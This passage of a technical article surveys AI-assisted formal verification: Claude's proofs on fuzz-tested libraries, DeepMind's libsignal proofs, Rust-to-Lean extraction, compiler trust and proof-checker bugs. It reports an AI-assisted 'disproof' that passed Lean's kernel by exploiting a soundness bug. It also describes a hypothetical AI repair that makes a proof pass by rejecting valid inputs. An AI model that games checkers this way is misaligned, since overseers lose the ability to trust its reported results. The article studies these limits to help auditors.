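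Trying to prove such a statement can also expose bugs. Claude found one in a decompressor, where a counter could drop below zero and cause writes outside the buffer. Suppose a counter called `left` holds the free space in the buffer, and the program subtracts the length of each piece it writes. If 2 bytes are left and the next piece is 3 bytes long, an unsigned 32-bit counter wraps around to 4,294,967,295 instead of becoming −1, so every later check for space passes. To prove the writes safe, a prover needs a loop invariant such as "`left` equals the number of free bytes". The subtraction preserves this invariant only if no piece is longer than `left`. If the prover can't establish that, the failed step shows where to look for a bug. A fuzzer would find the bug only if it happened to generate a file that produces a piece longer than `left`.

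This bug is one of five that the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина lists in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers would be unlikely to find it because they usually keep inputs small in order to run more of them. The others were an out-of-range read that depended on the order of file operations, a vulnerability in the XML parser libexpat, and a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. The outlet, citing another publication, puts the total number of bugs in the hundreds. Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the fixed versions.

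The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 per entry point. Rocq checks them, so no one needs to read them, but people still need to know what the 239 theorems cover. There are about two entry points per library, and each proof covers only the functions that its fuzz test calls, used as the test uses them, so "123 verified libraries" would be a misleading description. RBC-Ukraine adds that the results apply only to single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs in a model of Linux.

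The property is also weak. If someone compiled and fuzzed the faulty `largest`, it would pass, because returning 0 for a list of negative numbers doesn't cause a crash. A fuzz test can check more if it contains an assertion. For example, a test that compresses the input, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original would become a theorem that the round trip never loses data. How much an auditor learns therefore depends on what the fuzz tests assert, and those assertions were often written years before anyone thought of proving them.

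### Signal's encryption code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system in which AI agents proved a harder kind of property: that the code behind Signal's encryption protocol keeps messages secret. The same protocol protects conversations in WhatsApp and Google Messages, as ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) explains. The agents worked on a version of libsignal, the library that the Signal app uses, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors.

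A simplified version of how Signal changes its keys shows why the code needs a proof as well as the design. Each message gets a new key, which both phones calculate from the previous one with a function H:

```
k₁ = H(k₀)     k₂ = H(k₁)     k₃ = H(k₂)     ...
```

H is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. A thief who copies k₃ from a phone can't calculate k₂, so earlier messages stay secret. But the thief can calculate k₄, so the phones also keep mixing in fresh secrets from new key exchanges.

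Suppose a programmer writes H(k₀) where the code should use the latest key. Every message then has the same key. If both phones run the faulty code, all messages still arrive and decrypt, so ordinary tests pass. A proof about the protocol's design still holds, because the design is fine. But anyone who steals that one key can read the whole conversation, so nobody could prove that this code protects earlier messages.

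According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the theorems cover confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. They apply to PQXDH, the procedure that sets up the first shared secret, and to the Triple Ratchet, which changes the keys afterwards. The low-level cryptographic routines appear only as contracts and assumptions. In the simplified example, the proof would assume that nobody can reverse H and that the code for H is correct.

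According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team first set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different roles, such as writing specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others. The agents then defined the processor's instructions, its memory and the behaviour of a Linux process in Lean. Next, they wrote the specifications, along with 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol itself. Another 5.3 million lines connect this reasoning to the individual instructions in the compiled library.

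People were most involved in the specifications. Researchers worked with several models to translate Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed each one. The team reported that most of its effort went into this stage and wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired that they wanted to avoid having AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to students setting their own exam.

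According to Libnanews, about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description have to be correct but are not themselves proved. That is 0.4% of the Lean code, but three times the length of seL4's C code. Other programs could reuse the processor description, so a second project might need to review much less.

The agents also audited the finished proofs and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to check, which is about 65,000 lines if "codebase" means the Lean files. If people checked only what the agents flagged, they would miss any mistake the agents had overlooked. This is less of a concern because experts also reviewed every specification, and a wrong specification is the mistake Lean is least able to catch.

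DeepMind's team tested the system by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence than a failed proof attempt, and it shows that the specification isn't empty, since no program can violate an empty one. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both.

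The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they analysed, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. DeepMind says that no one had formally verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol before. The project took four weeks, but this is hard to compare with the 20 person-years for seL4 because, as Xataka reports, the team benefited from the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work and has not disclosed what the computation cost. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the app. Tom's Hardware points out that it probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy messages elsewhere.

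### Two theorems about a zero-knowledge system

A smaller project from earlier in the year shows in more detail what AI provers and people each contributed. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes work for the Ethereum Foundation on software for zero-knowledge virtual machines. These machines run a program and produce a short cryptographic certificate that it ran correctly, so others can confirm the result without rerunning the program. A bug in the underlying arithmetic can make every certificate worthless without causing a crash.

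The team applied its method to eight pieces of code from two Rust projects, Plonky3 and RISC Zero. The pieces include arithmetic in two number systems, polynomial evaluation, and a check that an item belongs to a hashed data set. Tools translated the Rust into Lean, and people wrote the specifications, either by hand or by taking definitions from ArkLib, a Lean library of cryptographic protocols.

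Folding, one of the operations they verified, shrinks a polynomial. Any polynomial f splits into its even and odd powers, f(x) = e(x²) + x · o(x²), and the folded polynomial is g = e + β · o, where β is a number chosen at random. For f(x) = 3 + 5x + 2x² + 4x³, the parts are e(y) = 3 + 2y and o(y) = 5 + 4y. With β = 10, this gives g(y) = 53 + 42y, which has half as many coefficients. In practice, the code works with values of f rather than its coefficients, using a formula such as:

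```
g(x²)  =  (f(x) + f(−x)) / 2  +  β · (f(x) − f(−x)) / (2x)
```

At x = 1, f(1) = 14 and f(−1) = −4, so the formula gives 5 + 10 · 9 = 95, which matches 53 + 42. The specification requires the Rust code to agree with ArkLib's definition for every polynomial. Klaus and colleagues report that a person still had to guide this proof by selecting the right algebraic lemmas from Lean's mathematical library.

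Aleph, an AI prover from Logical Intelligence, completed proofs of two simpler theorems in February 2026. They concern a Plonky3 function that calculates how many times to halve the data in the next round. The function returns the smallest of three numbers: the halvings left until the final size, the halvings left until new input arrives, and a fixed cap. The first theorem is that the result never exceeds the cap, and the second is that it never exceeds the number of halvings left until the final size.

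Aleph first proved a helper lemma that the result of "if a < b then a else b" is at most b. It then worked through the function's steps one at a time and applied the lemma at the end. It also found that the first theorem didn't need one of its assumptions. Lean's kernel checked both proofs.

An auditor should still read the two statements closely. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both, although it would never shrink anything. The second theorem also covers only the case where no new input is due. It would also be true in the other case, but Aleph wasn't asked to prove that. Someone who saw only the theorem's name, `arity_respects_target_distance`, would probably assume it covered every case.

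Klaus and colleagues found that AI provers coped well with branches, simple arithmetic and the repetitive steps that the translation from Rust creates, but people still had to find the loop invariants and decide what to assume about outside code. They based this on the two theorems and some informal experiments. Their finding about invariants already looks dated, because decompressors and image decoders process input in loops, and Claude could hardly have proved them safe for all inputs without finding invariants or something equivalent.

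### Programs that AI both wrote and proved

In almost all of these cases, people wrote the code. The exceptions are much smaller or have weaker proofs. One exception is the set of repairs to the OSS-Fuzz libraries, where Claude wrote both the repairs and the new proofs. But a proof that code doesn't crash is weak evidence that a repair is correct. Suppose a decompressor writes past the end of a buffer on certain files, some of them valid. A repair that rejects all those files would remove the crash and allow the proof to succeed, and only the library's ordinary tests might reveal that it had stopped working for some users.

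*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) is about a protocol that lets one computer check that another carried out a long calculation correctly. Claude and GPT wrote the Rust code, its contracts and the proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant. They also drafted the paper, including the proofs in it that no machine has checked. The human author designed the system and decided which statements to claim. An outside reviewer, Bernhard Müller, helped to clarify which results the machine-checked part covers. That part does not cover the step that replaces the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function, or the step that ties the certificate to the right inputs. Readers have to assess the AI-drafted arguments for those two steps themselves.

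The software that agents wrote under Philipp's supervision seems to be the largest body of code that AI has both written and proved. But most of its proofs, like those for the OSS-Fuzz libraries, rule out only run-time errors. No one seems to have published an AI-written program on the scale of libsignal with proofs that it does what its users need.

### What carries over to AI-written code

Proof checking works the same way for AI-written code as for human-written code, because it doesn't depend on trusting the program's author. A proof that the code never crashes is a good first requirement for AI-written code, since nobody has to specify what the program is for.

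Proving new code may even be easier than proving old code. The agents had to take the OSS-Fuzz libraries and libsignal as they were and prove whatever the compiler produced from them. An agent that writes a new program can choose a simpler algorithm or a language made for verification, as Philipp's agents did with SPARK. The developers of seL4 and CompCert had the same advantage.

The specifications are much harder to carry over. In each of the projects with human-written code, someone had already described what the code should do, or at least part of it:

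| Code | Existing description | Who wrote the formal specification | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries | Fuzz tests | Claude | No crash on inputs under 64 MB |
| libsignal | Signal's published protocol | People and models, with expert review | Secrecy and authentication |
| Plonky3 and RISC Zero | Protocol definitions, partly in ArkLib | People | Bounds and agreement with the definitions |
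| openHiTLS signature code | ML-DSA standard | AI agents, with human review | Agreement with the standard |

The last row comes from *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), in which AI agents verified part of openHiTLS, a cryptographic library in C. The code implements ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. A person set the scope and the outside assumptions, and the agents wrote the contracts and proofs. The agents first proved that the C code, working on actual memory, computes certain mathematical functions. They then proved that these functions match the standard, a result that applies to the C code only because of the first proof.

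Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the same approach applied to new code for the company's cryptographic library. Engineers turn each standard into a formal specification and prove that the Rust code meets it, with help from AI agents. The standard provides a description of what the code should do that is independent of the code itself.

A user who asks an agent for a booking system has no such standard, only a request in English. The agent could write the specification, but then its code would be checked against its own specification, which Chaudhuri wants to avoid. DeepMind's experience suggests that writing the specification would be most of the work. Its team spent most of its effort on specifications even though Signal's protocol already had detailed documentation.

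A later experiment suggests that AI finds more bugs when it is told what rule the code should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 searched for 21 known logic bugs in four projects, including the database SQLite. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow, often without causing a crash. In one method, Claude tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed. A bug counted as found only if Claude produced an input on which the faulty and corrected versions behaved differently. This method found 8 of the bugs when Claude had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied it. Ordinary code review by the same model found 11 bugs without being given the rule and 20 with it.

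The gap probably overstates what a specification would add in practice. The researchers already knew which rule each bug broke, and telling Claude that rule reveals part of the answer. An author who writes a contract in advance has to think of every rule that might matter. Some models also remembered many of the older bugs from training. But even the strongest model tested without the rules, Claude Mythos 5.2, missed 6 of the 21 bugs in code review, so models can't reliably work out from code alone what the code was supposed to do.

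AI-written code also lacks a history of use. OSS-Fuzz had tested the libraries long before Claude tried to prove anything about them, and many people rely on Signal every day. Years of testing and use remove many of the bugs that would block a proof, so agents working on new code will probably spend more of their time on repairs. Use can also reveal faults that the proofs miss. A decompressor that rejected every file would satisfy the theorem about crashes, but users of an established library would have noticed the problem long ago. For a decompressor that an agent has just written, the auditor needs a second theorem, such as the one de Moura describes for zlib, or at least a good set of files with known contents.

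## Is the program that runs the program that was proved?

A proof applies to one particular program text, which is often not the text that runs. For `Largest`, a compiler translates the proved Dafny program into Python. The Python then runs in an interpreter that another compiler produced from C, on a processor that may have its own faults. If any of these changes what the program does, the user gets wrong answers even though the proof is still valid.

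### What each design takes on trust

Three designs put the proof at different points of this chain. In the diagram, a double line is a proved link, and an arrow is a translation or execution step that users normally take on trust:

```
Dafny compiled to Python
  contract ══ Dafny program ──> Python ──> interpreter ──> processor

Rust extracted into Lean
  contract ══ Lean model <── Rust code ──> machine code ──> processor

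Proof about the binary
  contract ══ machine code ──> processor
```

In the Rust design, one tool translates the Rust code into a model that Lean checks, and the Rust compiler separately translates the same code into machine code. If the two translations give a piece of Rust different meanings, the proof applies to a different program from the one that runs.

| Link | Dafny compiled to Python | Rust extracted into Lean | Proof about the binary |
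|---|---|---|---|
| Request to contract | A person judges it | A person judges it | A person judges it |
| Contract to proved text | Proved, if Dafny's translator, Boogie and Z3 are right | Proved, if Lean's kernel is right | Proved, if the proof assistant's kernel is right |
| Proved text to source code | No such link | Assumed: Charon and Aeneas, or Hax | No such link |
| Source code to shipped code | Assumed or tested: Dafny's compiler | Assumed or tested: the Rust compiler | No such link |
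| Shipped code to behaviour | Assumed: the Python interpreter, operating system and processor | Assumed: the operating system and processor | Assumed: the models of the operating system and processor |
| Code outside the proof | Tested at best | Tested at best | Tested at best |

An auditor can ask any project for such a list. The cryptographic library mlkem-native publishes a document that lists what its developers have proved, what they assume and where the gaps are. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* lists what users of HACL*, an older verified library, have to trust: the proof framework F*, two compilers, the system libraries and any unverified code.

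Most of the vulnerabilities in a verified library can be in code that the proof doesn't cover. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One was a byte-order mistake that caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

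CompCert, the C compiler that Leroy's team proved correct, closes most of the link between source code and machine code. If S is the C program and M is the assembly code that CompCert produces from it, the theorem in words is:

```
if   CompCert turns S into M without reporting an error
and  S never does anything that C leaves undefined
then every observable behaviour of M is a permitted behaviour of S
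```

Observable behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, but not its speed or memory use. Under the theorem, every behaviour of M is one that S permits, but S may permit others because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In `f() + g()`, for example, the compiler may call either function first. If every permitted behaviour of S has been proved to meet a contract, then every behaviour of M meets it too. C attaches no meaning to operations such as reading past the end of an array, so the contract proof must also rule those out to satisfy the second condition.

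*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) outlines how to prove a compiler correct. The first step is to show that it translates each construct of the language correctly, and the second is to extend that result to whole programs by induction on their structure.

The theorem still depends on a description of the processor. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and found no case in which the proved part of CompCert silently produced wrong code. But they found that CompCert could emit a PowerPC instruction with a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the processor description left out that limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so the mistake was visible.

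No comparable compiler covers the whole of Rust or Python. Dafny's verifier and compiler have both had soundness bugs. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* covers a subset of the language that includes loops, arrays and recursive methods. Its compiler translates this subset into CakeML, which already has a verified compiler to machine code.

Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and checks each of its outputs instead. Alive2 does this for LLVM, the compiler framework that Rust uses to optimise code. It takes a function before and after an optimisation and has Z3 search for an input on which the new version does something the old one could not. Suppose that the optimiser makes this change, where x is a signed 8-bit number:

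```
before:  return (x * 2) / 2
after:   return x
```

Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127. If overflow wraps around, x = 100 is a counterexample to the optimisation, because 200 becomes −56 and the old version returns −28. In C, however, signed overflow is undefined, so LLVM marks the multiplication as one that never overflows. With that mark, no counterexample exists and the optimisation is valid.

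Alive2's developers reported 47 new bugs in LLVM in 2021. The tool unrolls each loop only a fixed number of times, so it can miss a bug that appears only after more iterations. It also doesn't check the translation from Rust to LLVM's intermediate representation. The seL4 researchers used translation validation to connect their proof about C code to the binary that an ordinary compiler produced.

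A validator checks the output of a translation, so it doesn't matter whether a compiler or a language model produced it. A Python validator would have been useful for the chatbot that had a model tidy up its compiled code. Zhang and colleagues describe a more limited role for the model, in which it only chooses among a compiler's existing optimisations. If each optimisation is correct, a poor choice can make the program slow but not wrong.

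The third option is to prove the compiled binary itself, as the OSS-Fuzz and libsignal projects did. A compiler bug then either makes the proof fail or leaves the proved property intact. However, someone has to describe the processor in the proof assistant, and that description can be wrong. For example, when a 64-bit Arm chip shifts a 64-bit register by an amount held in another register, it uses only the remainder after dividing that amount by 64, so a shift by 64 leaves the number unchanged. If the description gave 0 instead, a proof could establish something false about the real program. Developers can look for such mistakes by running the same instructions on the model and on a real chip, but these tests check only the cases they run. A binary proof also covers only those exact bytes, so an auditor should compare the proved file with the one that ships.

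### Carrying Rust into Lean

Charon and Aeneas work as a pair. Charon takes the Rust compiler's mid-level intermediate representation and turns it into a simpler typed one called LLBC. Aeneas then turns LLBC into Lean functions that have no memory or side effects. A small Rust function shows what changes:

```rust
fn add_one(x: &mut u32) { *x = *x + 1; }
```

In simplified form, the Lean version is:

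```lean
def add_one (x : U32) : Result U32 := x + 1
```

The Rust function changes a number in place, while the Lean function returns a new number. Aeneas can make this replacement because Rust's rules ensure that no other part of the program reads or changes the number while `add_one` is using it. `Result` records whether a call returns a value, stops with an error, or runs forever. `add_one` stops with an error if x is already the largest 32-bit number.

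Hax starts from an earlier representation inside the Rust compiler and simplifies it in a series of steps. It can produce input for several provers because different tools suit different goals, as Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues observe in *hax*. Its Lean output is newer than its F* output.

Neither tool accepts all of Rust. Klaus and colleagues, who used both for the Ethereum project, could not extract generic functions directly with Aeneas and also had trouble with calls to libraries outside the project. Their pipeline doesn't cover `unsafe` code. Because Plonky3's folding function, `fold_matrix`, was too general, they rewrote its core as a smaller function, `fold_step`, which works only on 64-bit integers. The proof that folding matches ArkLib's definition covers `fold_step`, not `fold_matrix`. They call the two functions equivalent but report no proof of it, so applying the result to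 `fold_matrix` requires an extra assumption.

The model and the code can also behave differently on overflow. Rust normally stops a program on overflow in debug builds, but wraps the number around in release builds. Both tools model the debug behaviour. Aleph's second theorem concerns a Plonky3 function that subtracts the final height from the current height. The theorem assumes that the current height is larger, so the subtraction cannot overflow and both builds agree with the model. But suppose a caller passes a current height of 3, a final height of 5 and a cap of 4, with no new input due. The Lean function stops with an error. In a release build, 3 − 5 wraps around to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the function returns the smaller of that and the cap, instructing the program to halve the data four more times. The proof of `fold_step` shows that none of its 13 arithmetic operations can overflow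 if its inputs are below the modulus, but no proof checks the production code that calls it.

### What Hax's translation can lose

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) describes more gaps, with short programs that demonstrate them. Symbolic Software is a frequent critic of Cryspen, which makes Hax, and its examples use Hax's F* output rather than its Lean output. The code is public, so anyone can check the examples.

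The ChaCha20 cipher repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places, but hax's library for F* declares the rotation function without defining what it computes. F* therefore can't distinguish a rotation by 16 from a rotation by 15, so a version with every amount off by one would pass the same checks. Standard test vectors would catch that mistake. The library assumes 113 operations in this way, about 19% of its description of integers.

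Tests help less with the digital signature scheme ML-DSA. The signer must keep generating candidates until one is small enough, because signatures that skip this step gradually reveal the secret key. In Rust, this is a `while` loop. If the programmer doesn't supply a quantity that shrinks on each pass, Hax fills in the constant 0. F* then requires the impossible condition 0 < 0 for another pass, so it can prove nothing about what the loop does. An unrelated limit in F* also prevented it from verifying the example file as a whole. According to Symbolic Software, projects put such modules on a list that F* accepts without full verification. An auditor should ask for that list.

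The Hax model omits some Rust code. Rust can run clean-up code automatically when a value goes out of scope, for example to wipe a key from memory. Hax reads the program before the compiler inserts the calls to this code, so a proof can't show that the wiping happens. Aeneas starts from a later representation, and Symbolic Software thinks Hax would have to do the same.

According to the critique, Hax does work for pure functions with bounded loops and precise contracts, where it produces genuine proof obligations. Klaus and colleagues, who cite the critique, used only that part of the language.

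### A model that Claude wrote

Charon, Aeneas and Hax at least translate code by fixed rules. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported using a language model instead. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of events.

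Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, accept that the bugs are real and call the result good news. But they object to treating such proofs as evidence that the toolkit is correct. When Claude reads TypeScript and writes Lean, the Lean is its interpretation of the code. Claude may have left out an error path or assumed that a function never calls back into its caller, and a proof about the Lean model will not reveal either mistake.

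They give an example from tests of AI-written TLA+ models. ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, lets the servers vote for a leader. The real code stores votes in a map, so a new vote from a server replaces its old one. The AI's model stored them in a set, which keeps both. If server 1 votes for A and then for B, the two versions contain:

```
real code:   server 1 → B
AI's model:  (server 1, A), (server 1, B)
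```

A theorem about how the model counts votes could be true without being reliable evidence about ZooKeeper. In another case, researchers asked Claude to model the database Etcd's implementation of the Raft algorithm. It produced essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's implementation. Across leading language models, the TLA+ specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

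This criticism doesn't undermine the 16 fixes. An engineer who finds a bug in a model can look for it in the real code, so a faulty model wastes only some time. But if the engineer finds no bugs in the model, there is no similar way to check that the real code has none.

Tolmach and Klaus prefer mechanical translation because fixing one wrong rule corrects every program it affects. They also recommend differential fuzzing, which runs the model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Fuzzing would expose the difference in ZooKeeper if an input made a server change its vote, but it can't show that the model and the program always agree. For a deliberately abstract model of a protocol, someone instead has to argue that the model allows everything the real program can do. Tolmach and Klaus say that AI formalisation tends to lack this argument.

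### FlashProve's three versions

FlashProve is a prototype that produces a cryptographic certificate that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Anthropic published it in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team proved the central theorems in Lean, but the system has a similar gap. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes three versions of the system: the paper, the protocol in Lean, and the code that runs. The team doesn't guarantee that all three agree, and someone has to compare the Lean statements with the other two by hand.

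Two programs can check a certificate. One, written in Lean, is slow but has been proved to accept only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The other, written in C++, is for everyday use. Testing links the C++ program to the proof, since the two programs agreed on every test certificate.

The program that creates certificates has no formal proof. This matters little to someone who only wants to know which model replied, because a correct checker would reject a false certificate. But the protocol is also meant to keep certain information secret, and a checker can't detect whether a faulty program has leaked some of it into a valid certificate.

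Even the Lean checker depends on Lean's compiler and on its runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. Someone testing a verified Lean program found a heap overflow in that runtime. The program's proof assumed that the runtime was correct, so it could not have exposed the bug.

### When the proof checker is wrong

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted proof that it should have rejected. Klaus and colleagues had written in a paper two months earlier that "AI output cannot compromise soundness", because the kernel checks every proof.

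On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and a new release came out that day.

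The bug was in how the kernel checked new data types. In simplified form, with `e` standing for some expression, the dangerous kind of definition is:

```lean
inductive Box (A : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | put : A → Box A n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Box Tree e → Tree
```

A `Box` has a number n attached, but nothing in the box uses it. To check `Tree`, the kernel replaced `Box Tree e` with a generated helper type. Because `Box` never uses n, the expression `e` given for it did not appear in the helper type, and the kernel never checked that `e` was a number. An author could put a nonsensical expression there, use it to prove False, and then prove that any program meets any contract.

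A person writing ordinary Lean could not do this by accident, because Lean checks `e` before the definition reaches the kernel. The author had to write a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel. A Lean file can contain such a program, so the bug still matters to an auditor who treats the agent as untrusted. Searching for `sorry` or listing axioms would not have caught the proof of False, because it needed neither. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), the bug also worked against comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs whose author may be dishonest.

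An independent checker should have rejected the proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes nanoda, a separate implementation of the kernel in Rust, which did check `e`. But versions more than a week old had an unrelated bug that made them accept the particular expression in Kumar's proof, so the proof exploited two bugs at once. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

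A second checker adds little if its code is copied from the first. Lean4lean had the bug too, because its code for data types is a port of the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* now runs the bad proof through 19 programs. Fifteen reject it, while an old version of the official kernel accepts it. An auditor should therefore use current versions of at least two kernels that different people wrote from scratch.

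Lean has had other bugs besides the July one. *Lean4Lean*, a 2024 paper about that checker, reports that earlier soundness bugs entered the kernel when its developers added features to make it faster. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed another bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it didn't affect comparator. They say the August release fixed several more, including one that did affect comparator. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then showed Lean marking an absurdly short proof as checked. This flaw was outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up strings.

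AI helped to find at least three of these flaws, so better models may find more. But a kernel bug is easier to recover from than most mistakes in the chain. A team that has kept its proof files can recheck them with the corrected kernel, and any proof that depended on the bug will fail.

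## Where does formal checking stop being practical?

A proof is impractical if it takes more work than preventing the failures is worth, or if nobody can state the property that matters. AI has greatly reduced the work of producing proofs, but it has helped people much less with stating what they want.

### How much proof a program needs

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI") describes Anthropic's project on fuzz-tested libraries, in which a binary with 18,000 RISC-V instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The seL4 proof had about 23 lines per line of C, but one line of C usually compiles to several instructions. At five instructions per line, Claude's proofs would have about 170 lines per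 line of C. They also prove less, because they cover only whether the program ends normally, while the seL4 proof covers what the kernel does.

A machine has to generate, store and check all those lines. At the same rate, a program with 10 million instructions would need about 330 million lines, nearly twice the total for all 123 libraries. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of earlier proofs to cut the cost substantially, according to РБК-Украина. But the number of lines per instruction could rise with program size, because proofs about large programs depend on longer chains of helper facts. In the Vero test of whole repositories, every agent failed on the same 10 of 43 projects.

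Computing costs are already low for single functions. Claude Opus 5.5's 1,007 proofs of competition problems cost an average of $1.78 each. Cost figures for large programs are harder to find, and DeepMind hasn't disclosed what its proof about Signal cost.

Human labour is easier to compare. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof, using a model of blockchain software, that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when it runs. If the sender's balance is too low at that point, processing of the whole block aborts. One proof of this property took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. The company would now expect agents to do more than 95% of the work and the whole proof to take less than a week, but it hasn't repeated the proof to check.

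astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, suggests that funders aim current and emerging AI tools at widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. Verifying programs of more than a million lines would take drastic advances in AI, on this view. These limits are a blogger's judgement rather than measurements, but they show the problem for auditors. The agents that ported Bun to Rust produced more than a million lines in 11 days.

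Checking time also matters, because a team wants to rerun its proofs after every change. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the organisers had to improve compilation speed before they could run thousands of proofs in continuous integration, the automatic checks run on each change.

### When a valid proof stops passing

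An SMT solver can fail to find a proof it found the day before for the same code, because of how it handles "for all" statements. One invariant of `Largest` is that `xs[k] <= best` for every k below `i`. The solver can't try every k, so it picks candidates from the expressions already in the formula. `Largest` has only a few candidates, but a large program may have thousands of "for all" statements, and each choice can introduce new expressions that lead to more choices.

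Renaming a variable or adding an unrelated function can change the order in which the solver tries these candidates. A proof that took one second may then run past its time limit. Engineers call this solver instability. A team can look for it by running each proof several times with different random seeds and renamed variables. Proofs that pass only sometimes will probably need repair later.

New solver versions cause the same trouble. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for moving data securely between memory buffers, which Ochem had proved correct in SPARK seven years earlier. The unchanged code no longer passed on the latest prover. Repairing it would have taken several days of rerunning proofs, extending time limits and adjusting assertions, and he kept putting this off.

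He gave an AI agent the code, the tools and his old blog post about the proof. With a few hints, it finished the repairs in about an hour. He then asked it to make the proofs easier for the prover, and it cut the time limit from 600 seconds to 120. Most of the time went on running the prover, which he thinks is much cheaper than running a large language model.

Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. This is also a single favourable case, because the code was known to be correct and already contained many assertions explaining why. After an ordinary code change, a failed proof may come from a real bug, so the agent has to decide whether to repair the code or the annotations.

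Lean and Rocq avoid part of the problem because the kernel checks a finished proof without searching. But people usually store the tactics that generate a proof, and these can break when a library renames a lemma. A proof about a binary covers only the exact bytes it was written for, and a one-line edit or a compiler upgrade can move instructions throughout the file. Regenerating 600,000 lines seems manageable for a library with a few releases a year, but much less so for a product that merges hundreds of changes a day.

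### Properties that people can and can't state

Crash freedom is the easiest property to specify, because verifiers such as SPARK have its rules built in. For functional correctness, someone has to write a contract, and languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean are well suited to this. Proving functional correctness is most practical where a standard already exists. For example, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel matches RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format.

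Describing existing behaviour can be harder. In the same project, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows the semantics of CPython, the standard implementation. Such proofs are still rare for AI-written code. But CPython is a large C program, so the proof needs a separate formal description of what CPython does, and that description could be wrong. The developers therefore ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

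Concurrency multiplies the number of cases. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared counter by reading it and then writing the new value. Their four steps can happen in six orders, and in four of these, both threads read the old value, so the counter goes up by only 1. With ten steps in each thread, there are 184,756 possible orders, and tests may repeatedly run the harmless ones.

TLA+ is a practical specification language for such designs. An engineer describes the steps and states a rule, such as "when both threads have finished, the counter has gone up by 2", and a tool called a model checker tries every order of the steps. Thoughtworks' *Formal verification* notes that Amazon Web Services checked the replication and fault-tolerance designs of its DynamoDB database this way. The consultancy also suggests Quint, which has the same underlying logic but a syntax closer to TypeScript.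 Quint can generate example runs for testing the real code, which helps catch differences between the model and the code. The model checker usually covers only a small system of fixed size, such as three servers.

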